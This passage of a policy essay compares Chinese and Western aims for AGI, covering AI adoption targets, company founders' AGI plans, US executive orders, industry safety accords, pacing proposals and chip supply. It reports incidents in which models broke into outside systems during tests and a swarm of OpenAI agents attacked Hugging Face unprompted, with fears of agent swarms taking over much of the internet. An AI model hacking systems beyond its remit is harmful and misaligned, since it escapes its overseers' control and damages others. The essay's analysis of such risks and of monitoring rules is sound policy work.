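Arcesati, who works at the German research institute MERICS, doubts that adoption will necessarily bring these gains. She regards the 70% and 90% figures as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts, not as targets anyone can precisely enforce. The city of Chongqing responded to the signal in July 2026 by copying the 90% figure into its own plan for 2030, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). But many local governments are short of money, many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit, and state-owned enterprises may be too rigid to reorganise their work around AI. A factory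 can install robots without becoming more productive, so Arcesati would judge the policy by output per worker in each industry rather than by the number of robots.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium writes in the DigiChina forum that local officials in China rushed to build data centres to meet digitalisation targets, often without regard to demand or power supply. Officials under pressure to report 90% adoption could waste money in the same way.

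We can't infer from the productivity motive whether Beijing wants AGI. A machine that could do most intellectual work would raise productivity more than any earlier technology, so a government that thought AGI was close might pursue it for the same reasons it now gives for AI+. But AGI would also threaten far more jobs than today's AI does. The State Council wants to steer innovation towards areas that create jobs and to soften AI's effect on employment, which suggests it would have mixed feelings about a machine able to replace most office workers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say it is unclear whether China's top leaders see AGI as desirable.

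### Is AGI part of the state's strategy?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in 2025 that China was not racing towards AGI. They wrote that most of the government's influential advisers did not think AGI was imminent and considered current methods promising but probably inadequate. The leadership had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a state project like the Manhattan Project. Rinehart similarly concluded that China was racing to spread AI through its economy. He cited the 2024 session of China's legislature, where most delegates treated AGI as a distant goal, although some had called for an AGI "moonshot" the year before. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan describes competition over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, which he attributes partly to Beijing's policies and partly to a shortage of advanced chips.

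ChinaTalk also judged that its sceptic had the better case, especially about government policy. The sceptic notes that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators to approve its public release. A government desperate to win a race would be unlikely to accept such a delay for the sake of political control. However, Baidu could keep developing better models while it waited.

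The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, rejected this view in October 2025. It argues that the Party sees frontier research and diffusion as parts of one strategy. Spreading AI through the economy brings in money and political support, while frontier research gives China control of the technology and may lead to AGI. As evidence that the state wants AGI, it cites a series of official projects:

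- In 2020, the Beijing government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.
- In 2023, Beijing's city government promised to explore "new paths toward AGI", including robots and systems modelled on the brain.
- In 2024, the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a centre for AGI software.
- In April 2025, Shanghai announced a programme covering several branches of AGI research.

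These projects strongly suggest that the Chinese state has some interest in AGI. Jamestown goes much further and claims that AGI is a "top-priority project", but its reading of the national texts doesn't support that claim. It says AI+ encourages companies with operating logics rooted in general intelligence, but the State Council wrote only of companies whose operations are "based on AI". It also treats Xi's 2018 support for basic research as evidence of AGI ambitions, though it acknowledges that he didn't use the term. A government could want basic research to make better chips, medicines or weapons. If all such research counts as pursuit of AGI, almost no Chinese science policy could be evidence against Jamestown's conclusion.

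*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) provides more specific evidence from two projects in the city. In 2021, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" to bring AI into Wuhan's industries. In 2022, Peking University helped found an institute to build a "social simulator", a virtual society in which officials could test policies and look for early signs of trouble. The researchers involved expect AI to become more general as it learns from the life of a real city, and plan to extend the system across the country. A January 2025 funding guide from China's main science foundation included related simulations under AGI research.

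Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) conclude that building AGI is a national goal for China. In Wuhan, public money does support researchers who are trying to build it. But officials had other reasons to fund the work, since it would give them better-run factories and closer supervision of society even if AGI never emerged. We therefore can't tell from the funding how much they value AGI itself.

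Qian better explains how AGI research and AI+ fit together. She finds that state-backed laboratories interpret AI+ creatively to justify AGI work they already wanted to do, for example by presenting it as research on AI agents or AI for science. They would have little need to do this if the leadership had already made AGI a top priority. Scientists also influence officials. The five-year plan's list of promising technologies, which includes robots and groups of cooperating AI agents, closely follows language that leading scientists had used in 2024 and 2025. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, holds that AGI must be able to sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them, as well as process data. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning it is interested in AGI but not convinced that AGI is close and will transform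 everything.

The texts suggest that the Chinese state supports AGI research but does not treat it as a top priority. It funds this research and has encouraged it in a national plan since March 2026, but it sets numerical targets only for AI adoption. The planning commission coordinates AI+, while no agency has an equivalent public mandate for AGI. The government could be hiding a larger effort, though the computing power required would be hard to conceal.

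Much of the disagreement also comes from different standards. ChinaTalk's standard is whether Chinese leaders expect AGI within years and are investing accordingly, while Jamestown's is whether they hope to achieve it eventually. Chinese leaders could meet the second standard without meeting the first. The first matters more for a decision about slowing down, because a government has little reason to rush toward a goal it considers distant.

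Beijing could change its mind quickly. ChinaTalk's debate, held in early 2025 before AI+ and the five-year plan, ended with a description of what would signal a change: officials or large investors concentrating resources on AGI while altering their public tone. The tone has since changed a little, and the five-year plan mentions very large computing clusters, though only as a possibility to study. Qian quotes the American policy analyst Dean Ball, who was relieved in December 2025 that China did not seem convinced about AGI, but worried that if it became convinced later, catching up would cost more and it might act dangerously.

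### What the companies want

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has been the clearest about his ambitions. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to AGI. In July, an edited transcript of a reportedly four-hour investor meeting spread through the Chinese press. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, emphasises Liang's preference for an ultimate goal over short-term gains. The published accounts are summaries and selected quotations, so we should not rely too heavily on any single phrase.

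According to 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek had only one main aim, AGI. He described the route as a staircase:

1. In 2025, DeepSeek worked on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model solves a problem in written steps.
2. In 2026, it was working on agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.
3. Next comes continual learning. An employee learns from months on the job, but a current model needs someone to supply all the relevant background for each new task.
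4. A model that can keep learning could then help to develop more advanced AI, which would be a form of recursive self-improvement.
5. Robots come last.

Liang called this a "gradual singularity", so he seems to expect AI to speed up its own development without a sudden explosion. 金融界's *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), another Chinese account, adds that he sees products as by-products of the search for AGI. He planned to avoid video generation and other popular businesses because he thought giving them up would improve DeepSeek's chances.

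Founders often talk about AGI to attract money, but Liang told investors that DeepSeek would seek only a reasonable profit and that a full turn to commercial business was still very distant. That would put off an investor looking for quick returns, so it is more persuasive evidence that he is serious about AGI than a promise that AGI will make everyone rich. It doesn't prove that he would sacrifice profit for AGI if the two conflicted.

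Liang's plan is also not an obvious bid for domination. He said DeepSeek would not release a weak model while keeping a stronger one for itself, and that history would abandon anyone who tried to monopolise AI's benefits. If DeepSeek kept this promise, its rivals could download its best model, and neither the company nor the Chinese state would gain a lasting lead from the model alone. But DeepSeek might not keep the promise if it succeeded. Beijing could forbid the release of a model it considered strategically important, and Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan leaves companies free to keep their models closed.

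Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, has gone further in public. According to ChinaTalk, he called AGI the company's ultimate goal in early 2025. He reasoned that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so machines able to do most human work would create the world's largest industry. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. His argument about wages is commercial, and it depends on machines replacing workers, an effect the State Council hopes to soften.

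Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, has described AGI as the only meaningful thing to work on for the next ten years. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports on a conference in Beijing in January, where Yang recounted a conversation with his company's chatbot, Kimi. He concluded from it that abandoning AGI would limit what human civilisation could become, and that fear must not stop progress. This argument for building AGI doesn't depend on what American companies do, so if Yang means it, an American slowdown would not by itself persuade him to slow down.

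Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), has talked about research on superintelligence and on "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI that is smarter than people under their control. At the January conference he said he hoped that continual learning and new model architectures might make machines slightly more capable than humans, and that he wanted to teach machines to criticise and improve their own work. But he warned that China's gap with America might be widening, because American companies keep most of their best models closed.

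Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at Tencent who previously worked at OpenAI, was more cautious about Chinese research as a whole. He said Chinese teams were excellent at reproducing a method once someone had shown it worked, but still preferred safe problems. When asked to explore continual learning, he said, they did not know whether it was possible. If he was right, Chinese companies could stay close behind the leaders for years and still struggle to be the first to take the steps on Liang's staircase.

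Other Chinese executives have been less enthusiastic. Robin Li of Baidu said the most powerful AI of the time was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to reach it. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei contrasts China's interest in practical problems with an American interest in philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. Even at Alibaba, the researcher Lin Junyang said that serving customers used up most of the computing power, leaving little for the next generation of research.

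Chan names Liang and Wu as exceptions in a Chinese industry that talks less about AGI than the American one. The statements from Zhipu and Moonshot suggest there are more exceptions. Qian reports that many Chinese governance researchers still think only DeepSeek, and perhaps Zhipu, is really pursuing AGI. The researchers may be right about what companies do day to day, but several of the companies that build China's best models say they aim to build AGI.

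### AGI through robots and the physical world

American laboratories mostly expect AI to improve itself by writing software and doing AI research. Qian finds that many Chinese researchers instead expect AGI to need experience of the physical world. Their loop is longer and starts with a model that processes images and sound as well as text. The model then learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, using a "world model". A robot then acts, compares the result with the prediction, and sends the difference back as training data.

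Wu argues that AI must learn from the physical world to surpass its training, because existing data can contain only what people have already expressed. For example, a language model may have learned from text that glasses are slippery and water is heavy, but a robot lifting a full glass learns how hard to grip that glass to avoid spilling the water. Thousands of robots working in factories and homes would collect experience that nobody had written down.

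Chinese interest in embodied AI dates back at least to the 1980s, when Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University began studying it. Zhang believes that intelligence cannot develop properly apart from a body and its environment. He expects AI to learn first from people, then from virtual worlds and finally from the physical world. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also describes robots as central to a broader Chinese vision of AGI, while many Western scientists and companies regard language models as the most promising path.

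Qian also gives practical reasons for the idea's appeal. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips than American ones, so they would have a better chance if computing power were not decisive. China can also make robots cheaply and has many factories to use them in. The government is worried about a shrinking workforce, so officials who want more labour can support the same robotics projects as scientists who want AGI. These incentives make the theory's popularity in China weak evidence that it is right, though they don't show that it is wrong. The American preference for software is similarly weak evidence, since a software approach favours a country with plenty of chips.

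A comparison of the main companies shows no single Chinese approach. Most of the comparison comes from Qian, and the DeepSeek entry is based on Liang's remarks to investors.

| Company | Emphasis in its work towards advanced AI |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Agents, continual learning and AI that helps with AI research; robots last |
| Zhipu | Coding agents, with some early investment in AI for the physical world |
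| MiniMax | Models that combine text, images and sound |
| ByteDance and Tencent | World models |
| Alibaba | Learning from use in the physical world, including software for robots |

DeepSeek fits Qian's pattern least well, and Liang's route is much closer to the American one. He said world models had little to do with the upper limit of intelligence, and he placed robots after self-improvement instead of treating them as a condition for it.

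The physical route to AGI would probably be slower. Software can run thousands of experiments in the time a robot takes to learn to stack shelves, and someone has to build, power and repair the robots. In *Embodied AI*, Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) found that neither China nor the West had yet built the fully autonomous systems that this kind of AGI would require. If Chinese leaders accept the theory, they have less reason to fear that a rival will pull far ahead in a few months through software alone. They may feel less pressure to race, but may also take warnings about a sudden intelligence explosion less seriously.

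Some Chinese laboratories are nevertheless working on software that improves AI, without calling it recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that fed records of its agents' work back into their training. It also reported that the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said AI was producing 80% of its new code. Writing code is only part of AI research, so neither result means AI can improve itself without people. Qian does not think either organisation was hiding its ambitions, because automating programming is profitable whatever a company believes about AGI.

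Chinese companies could therefore come close to recursive self-improvement before the government decides whether it wants that. The new five-year plan makes this somewhat more likely. Ben Murphy of CSET notes in the DigiChina forum that the plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes on state-funded projects.

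## What do Western governments say they want from advanced AI?

The American government says more openly than China's that it wants to be first in AI, but its documents are less clear about what it wants to be first to achieve.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called outright for a race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its recommendation of a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire it. Because the commission can only make recommendations, the standards used above for Chinese texts would place its report alongside the advice of an expert committee, as a weak guide to what the government will do.

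The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has much more authority. Its title begins with "Winning the Race", and it calls winning "imperative" for the United States and its allies. But the race it describes is broader than a race to AGI. The plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It also says that slow adoption by large, established organisations is holding AI back, a complaint that would fit into China's AI+ programme. In November 2025 Trump started the Genesis Mission, which his order likened to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI to speed up scientific research.

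Trump's language became grander in autumn 2026. On 22 September he told the United Nations that America would keep racing to become the undisputed leader in AI, and he rejected "globalist" control of the technology (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). He also promised to encourage AI rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal efforts, which he said would keep America in the lead and improve Americans' lives (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*).

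These statements may not be a commitment to build superintelligence, although they sound like one. On 29 September, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term presumably also covers tools such as the AI-powered guide to federal services that he had launched that morning. American documents are therefore now ambiguous in the same way as Chinese ones that use *tongyong*, and a foreign analyst who took the new term literally would overestimate how much Washington has committed to.

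### Growth, military power and keeping China behind

American officials give several reasons for wanting to win, and they often run them together. The reasons matter because they would justify different policies.

One goal is economic growth. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Trump says AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. But America can grow richer from AI even if China does too, so growth alone is a weak reason to insist on being first. In the game described earlier, growth raises the value of both sharing the technology and leading alone.

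Military power is different because it depends on what rivals have. In the same speech, which Abiri (2025) quotes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Vance said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence and surveillance. A government worried about this gains from a lead in AI even if the lead adds nothing to its economy.

A third motive is to deny China the lead, as in Treasury Secretary Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China won. Slowing China down would serve this purpose just as well as speeding America up. A government that cared only about denying China the lead could also accept a slowdown that reliably bound both countries, since it would have no separate wish to dominate.

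We can't rank these motives from the documents, because "winning" would serve all of them. But they conflict in some decisions. Selling advanced chips to China, for example, earns money for American companies but helps a military rival.

### What Washington does to restrain its own laboratories

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to AGI by two government priorities: avoiding anything that would slow its own developers, and trying to slow its competitors. The Trump administration's domestic policy fitted the first priority fairly well until June 2026.

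On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a sharp change of course. The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). It was mainly about hacking, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists cybersecurity and the prosecution of cybercrime alongside the voluntary scheme.

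Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, although the June order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

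The withdrawal shows that the US government can stop an American release within days and without a new law, even while it sees itself as racing China. The withdrawal is much weaker evidence that the government fears losing control of AI. Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreigners, so officials may have worried mainly about who would use the models. Withdrawing a model also does not prevent its developer from using it for research, where recursive self-improvement would happen.

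Another, less flattering explanation is hostility to Anthropic, which Trump's circle had long disliked. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, a fellow at the libertarian think tank, said the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". But the later limits on OpenAI suggest that this hostility was not the only reason.

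Legal critics had already objected to the order. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it contained the basis for workable regulation but should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Later events have supported Heath's criticism, which was published four days before the withdrawal. In October, Conner found that the government still had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some people in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation. Chinese developers may have clearer rules, since the Cyberspace Administration publishes the measures under which it delays their models.

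Trump's next step was gentler. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
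2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord's first layer concerns loss of control, and it followed several incidents in which companies' models had broken into outside systems during tests. But companies could ignore the accord without breaking the law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

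The binding American rules come from the states. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, describes the California and New York laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits.

| State law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
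| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

These duties make it harder for a company to hide a danger. They do not limit how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may build the next one, so a developer could comply with all of them and still race.

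### What the laboratories ask for

Many people who build advanced AI want the government to go further. In June, Amodei said the executive order should have required testing for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well as cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 28 July, employees of several companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

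The letter's signatories warned that automated AI research might soon outpace people's ability to understand or control its results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, so that governments and companies would have the option to slow down. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, so someone who thinks America should race today but might need to stop later could sign such a letter.

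Amodei went further in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being instructed to. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet by infecting computers and controlling them together.

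Amodei says he did not support a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so researchers would have learned little about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models do show such behaviour, and he thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This answers the argument that slowing AI also slows safety research, but only until researchers have learned what they can from today's models.

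Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He also wanted export controls against China to cover both powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

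By November he had turned these ideas into an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the proposals:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) or started using one internally. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
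3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. A significantly stronger model might have to wait before helping to build the next one.
5. The law would moderate the rate of progress across the whole industry.

The second and fourth principles would change the most. The June order and the accord leave a company free to use a powerful model internally as soon as it is ready, while Amodei's law would regulate that use directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and postponed training its next model from November to January. Its wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei suggests for everyone, as one would expect from a company that fears losing ground if it slows down alone.

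Amodei disagrees with the administration much more about pace and regulation than about China. He calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. To address the fear that China would catch up, he proposes combining domestic rules with export controls, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection against theft and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

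This combination would also suit Anthropic commercially. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A rule that slowed everyone equally would help preserve its lead. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason not to let it write the rules, but not a good reason to dismiss them, because mandatory testing and government powers to block training would bind Anthropic too.

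The industry is also divided. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters of the September essay, but not Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the November proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto it. American policy could therefore stay much the same even if most of Congress and several leading laboratories wanted it to change.

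### Europe and Britain

The European Union has gone further than Washington in regulating advanced AI by law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

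The delays to the Act mostly affect its rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It wanted to reduce the burden on European businesses, many of which use AI without developing it. The proposal left the duties of frontier developers largely unchanged, so it is stronger evidence of Europe's wish to spread AI than of any loss of interest in catastrophic risks.

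Like China, the EU wants to spread AI through its economy. It aims for 75% of its companies to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. Like the State Council's 90% target for smart devices and agents, this is easier to meet than it sounds, since a firm that only rents cloud storage may count. In October 2025 the European Commission announced about €1 billion for bringing AI into industries and public services.

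In its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025, the European Commission said it wanted to make Europe "a global leader" in AI (quoted in Abiri). The plan includes very large computing centres for training advanced models. But Europe has no laboratory that matches the leading American ones, and it can gain more in the next few years by helping its hospitals and factories use AI than by trying to reach AGI first. China's shortage of advanced chips gives it a similar incentive.

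Britain's government also puts adoption first. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 aims to raise productivity, improve public services, expand computing power and support British AI companies. Britain has no general AI law like the EU's. Its main contribution to frontier safety is the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests leading companies' models with their cooperation and funds research on keeping AI under control. The institute can warn a company about a model but cannot block the model's release.

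The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security. The change is hard to convey in Chinese, where *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The institute kept working on loss of control, so a foreign observer going only by the new name would have misjudged Britain's concerns.

### Does talk of a race mainly serve the companies?

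Some critics think American leaders and companies exaggerate the race with China in order to avoid regulation. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes more secure by giving up safety oversight to lead in AI. In 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The ban never became law, but it could have blocked the state laws described above.

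Companies have used the same argument. When the government asked for advice on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI also cited the race when it opposed restrictions on using copyrighted material. OpenAI would save money without those restrictions even if China had no AI industry, so its appeal to national security deserves some suspicion.

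In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues that the evidence for a race to superintelligence is weak, and that acting as if one were under way could start one. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that AI could at some point let the leading country make its advantage permanent.

Those who think the competition is real argue that the self-improvement loop described earlier could make even a small lead impossible to overcome. Amadori and colleagues call this the "dominance doctrine". On this view, companies may be right that there is a race even if they benefit from saying so.

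Abiri replies that leads in AI do not last. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But these figures come from people voting on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Two models can seem equally good in conversation while one is much better at AI research, the ability that matters for the dominance doctrine. The figures also describe a period before AI did much of that research. They are good evidence against giving up safety for an ordinary commercial lead, but weak evidence about an intelligence explosion.

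Abiri also argues that good regulation can speed up innovation, citing the car industry's experience with environmental standards. Clear rules might well have spared AI companies some of their confusion in June. But carmakers had years to adapt, and a frontier developer may worry about a rival only months behind.

A rule matters more to the competition the longer it delays developers. A company can report an incident within 72 hours without giving China any noticeable advantage, so the race is a poor argument against the state laws. But if a developer led its Chinese rivals by six months, a mandatory 90-day wait that delayed it by the full 90 days would halve its lead unless they waited too.

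## What do spending, chips and model releases show about each side's priorities?

Officials can overstate or hide their ambitions, but data centres cost billions of dollars and are visible in satellite images. Spending is therefore a useful check on the documents described so far, as long as the figures are comparable.

The four largest American cloud companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. No available Chinese figure is exactly comparable. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) gives Alibaba's plans and the size of a new state fund. DC Journal's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, an opinion piece, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast for Chinese cloud companies.

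| Amount | Who spends it | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $650 billion | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 2026 | Announced AI spending |
| About $80 billion | Microsoft | 2025 | Capital spending on AI |
| $70 billion | Chinese cloud companies | 2025 | Forecast investment, with capital spending up 65% |
| Over $53 billion | Alibaba | Three years | Planned investment in AI |
| $138 billion | Chinese state venture capital fund | 20 years | Several technologies, including robotics |

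The four American companies plan to spend about nine times the $70 billion forecast for Chinese cloud companies. That ratio overstates the gap, because the Chinese figure is a year older and Chinese spending was growing fast. State money does not obviously fill the gap, since the whole venture fund would provide only about $7 billion a year even if it all went to AI. However, these figures exclude Beijing's electricity subsidies for data centres and its support for chipmakers.

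The $650 billion is also weak evidence of what Washington wants, because private companies are spending it in the hope of selling services. Chan notes that Chinese companies have far less access to capital than their American rivals. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what companies on each side can afford than of how much either government values AGI.

### What limits China's computing power

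*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres with the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. They measured the cooling equipment in satellite images of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, to estimate how much electricity the computers inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the buildings probably held.

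Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site has the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

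The national gap is smaller than the gap between these two sites. America has roughly seven times China's total computing capacity according to Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and nine times according to Parrack (2026) in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

China's main problem is making enough good chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Huawei accounted for only about half of the sales of Chinese-made AI chips in 2025, but doubling its computing power to include other Chinese makers would still give China less than 8% of Nvidia's total.

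American-led export controls are a large part of the reason. The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from using the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and kept the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and more chipmaking tools in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the rest.

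Memory is an even tighter limit for now. An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory beside its processor, and China makes few of them. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made stacks, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Electricity is a much smaller problem for China than chips. Chan reports that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and that in four years it has added as much as the entire American grid. Meanwhile, American companies increasingly complain of power shortages. The Chinese writer Zhou Li (2026) says in *从技术变革到全球治理* that the industry generally believes electricity has replaced chips as the main constraint on AI, which may be true in America but is not yet true in China. Cheap power lets Huawei run larger numbers of less efficient chips, but only if manufacturers can produce enough of them.

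Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that they could legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Some obtained smuggled chips. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At Epoch AI's price of roughly $40,000 for a B300, one of Nvidia's best chips, that would buy about 70% as much computing power as Huawei will produce this year. The actual computing power is probably lower, since smugglers charge a premium.

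### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese developers have stayed much closer to the frontier than their computing power would suggest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with the best publicly available closed models. For each open model, he finds the date when a closed model first reached the same score on a broad index. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot released it a month earlier. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so any single figure depends partly on the measurement date.

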